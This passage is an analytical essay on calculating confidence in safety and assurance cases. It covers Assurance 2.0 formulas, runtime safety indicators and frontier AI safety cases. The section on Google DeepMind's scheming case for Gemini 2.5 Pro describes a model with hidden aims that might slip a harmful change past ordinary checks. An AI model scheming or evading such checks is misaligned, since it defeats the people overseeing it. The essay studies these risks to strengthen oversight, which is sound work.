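In one kind of case, a claim rests on 20 subclaims, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 5%. The average is 90.5%, although the argument needs all 20 to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people using Assurance 2.0 first check whether the argument is sound, so they would reject the weak subclaim before calculating anything. That deals with the extreme case, but a subclaim at 70% might pass the check. The average would then be 93.8%, which hides the weakness from anyone who looks only at that figure.

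Another counterexample concerns how finely developers divide an argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments usually have natural divisions. Their method also offers a better answer by letting developers weight each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the ten new parts share the weight of the original, the result stays at 72.5%, but the developers then have to justify the weights.

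The last example is an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. In one method, lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, which would reduce confidence in the system's safety to almost zero.

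That multiplication can go wrong too. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are independent enough, and get 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though the additional evidence was favourable. If the methods overlapped completely, confidence should fall back to 95%, as another of their formulas implies.

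The formula used to combine confidence in subclaims can affect the result more than the evidence does. For three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give an overall confidence anywhere from 55%, if the doubts add up, to 99.7%, if each subclaim independently removes doubts about the same conclusion. A developer who wants a high number therefore has an incentive to describe the evidence as independent.

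Many practitioners distrust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The numbers seem most useful for finding weak parts of an argument and testing how much the conclusion depends on them. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the absolute values from their earlier formulas had little significance.

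### Updating confidence during operation

Operating experience can reveal doubts that nobody had before release. Some developers therefore attach "safety performance indicators" to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that the system must not cross. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses such indicators to change the confidence in a claim while the system runs.

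Herd and colleagues use the example of a car's detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With *r* successes and *s* failures, their method assigns *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) to belief in the claim, *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) to disbelief and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2) to uncertainty. That gives 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and 0.1% uncertainty. Because the test images may not represent real roads, they then increase the uncertainty by hand.

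During operation, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the detector misses in each camera frame and counts a share above the threshold as a violation. Periods without violations raise confidence gradually, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. An ordinary statistical update would change little after a long run of good results. After 10,000 successes, for example, one failure lowers the estimated success rate from 99.99% to 99.98%. The faster reaction to violations is useful as an alarm, but it means the result is no longer an ordinary probability that the claim is true.

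Herd and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. That information isn't available on a real road, so a car there would need another way to detect mistakes. An indicator can also count low-confidence results, which for an abstaining verifier would be its abstention rate. Operators can measure this rate without knowing the right answers, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. A steady rate provides only weak reassurance, because a verifier can give wrong results with high confidence in new conditions.

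### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to write safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from aviation and nuclear power don't transfer easily. Engineers specify what an aircraft's control system should do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A supplier may also change a model after other companies have built products on it.

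Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an illustrative case arguing that a model can't help criminals cause serious harm through cyberattacks. One claim rested on only seven components, but 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach this level where the components involve predictions, and a full case would have many more components.

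Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in their example safety case with two formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending for general use in August 2025, because both ignore how the subclaims support the conclusion. A better formula would help where several pieces of evidence independently support one claim, but not where every step has to succeed. In one part of the example, the developer must detect a new kind of attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chances of success at 48%, 81% and 56%. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example in 2025, they still got the product of the three estimates, 21.8%, because each later estimate already assumes that the previous step succeeded.

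In its safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model with hidden aims could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have these abilities. Six people reviewed the case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each working about one day a week for three months.

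The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but if a harmful change can pass ordinary checks by mistake, a model might get one through on purpose without exceptional stealth. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost the firm just over $460 million, less than the $1 billion in losses the reviewers used to define severe harm.

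The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. The company did not analyze how critical its claims were or how much confidence they needed, so readers had no standard for deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. The reviewers did not calculate a confidence figure because the case still contained unresolved defeaters.

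The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than the company intended. They also said that the case's gaps reflect the state of the field and praised the company for publishing it.

### Who accepts the doubt, and what reopens the case

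The person who accepts a residual doubt needs the authority to stop the system, and preferably shouldn't be the person whose work is in question. In the children's ward, this could be the medical director but not the verifier's developer. Barrett and colleagues expect executives to make the decision at AI companies, possibly with limited technical knowledge, so the doubts have to be explained in a form they can understand. Executives could not tell from a confidence figure alone which assumption could fail.

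An independent reviewer can check the developer's estimates first. *Lessons from External Review* suggests that reviewers estimate the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's figure, which could influence them. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party validate each case, and that a registry keep the approved versions so auditors can trace changes.

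The record of an accepted doubt should state its estimated size, who accepted it and what would cancel the acceptance. The medical director might accept the night-shift doubt for three months. The hospital would reopen the case sooner if spot checks found that more than 1 in 50 weights were too high by the critical amount, or if the ward bought new scales.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found no statement in it of what observations would invalidate it. That matters because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them, including situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. Such a case needs new tests at least whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. If an outside supplier can update the model without notice, the operator may not know when to reopen the case. The operator can insist on a fixed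 version or, failing that, regularly rerun a set of test cases and suspend the system's authority to act if the results change.
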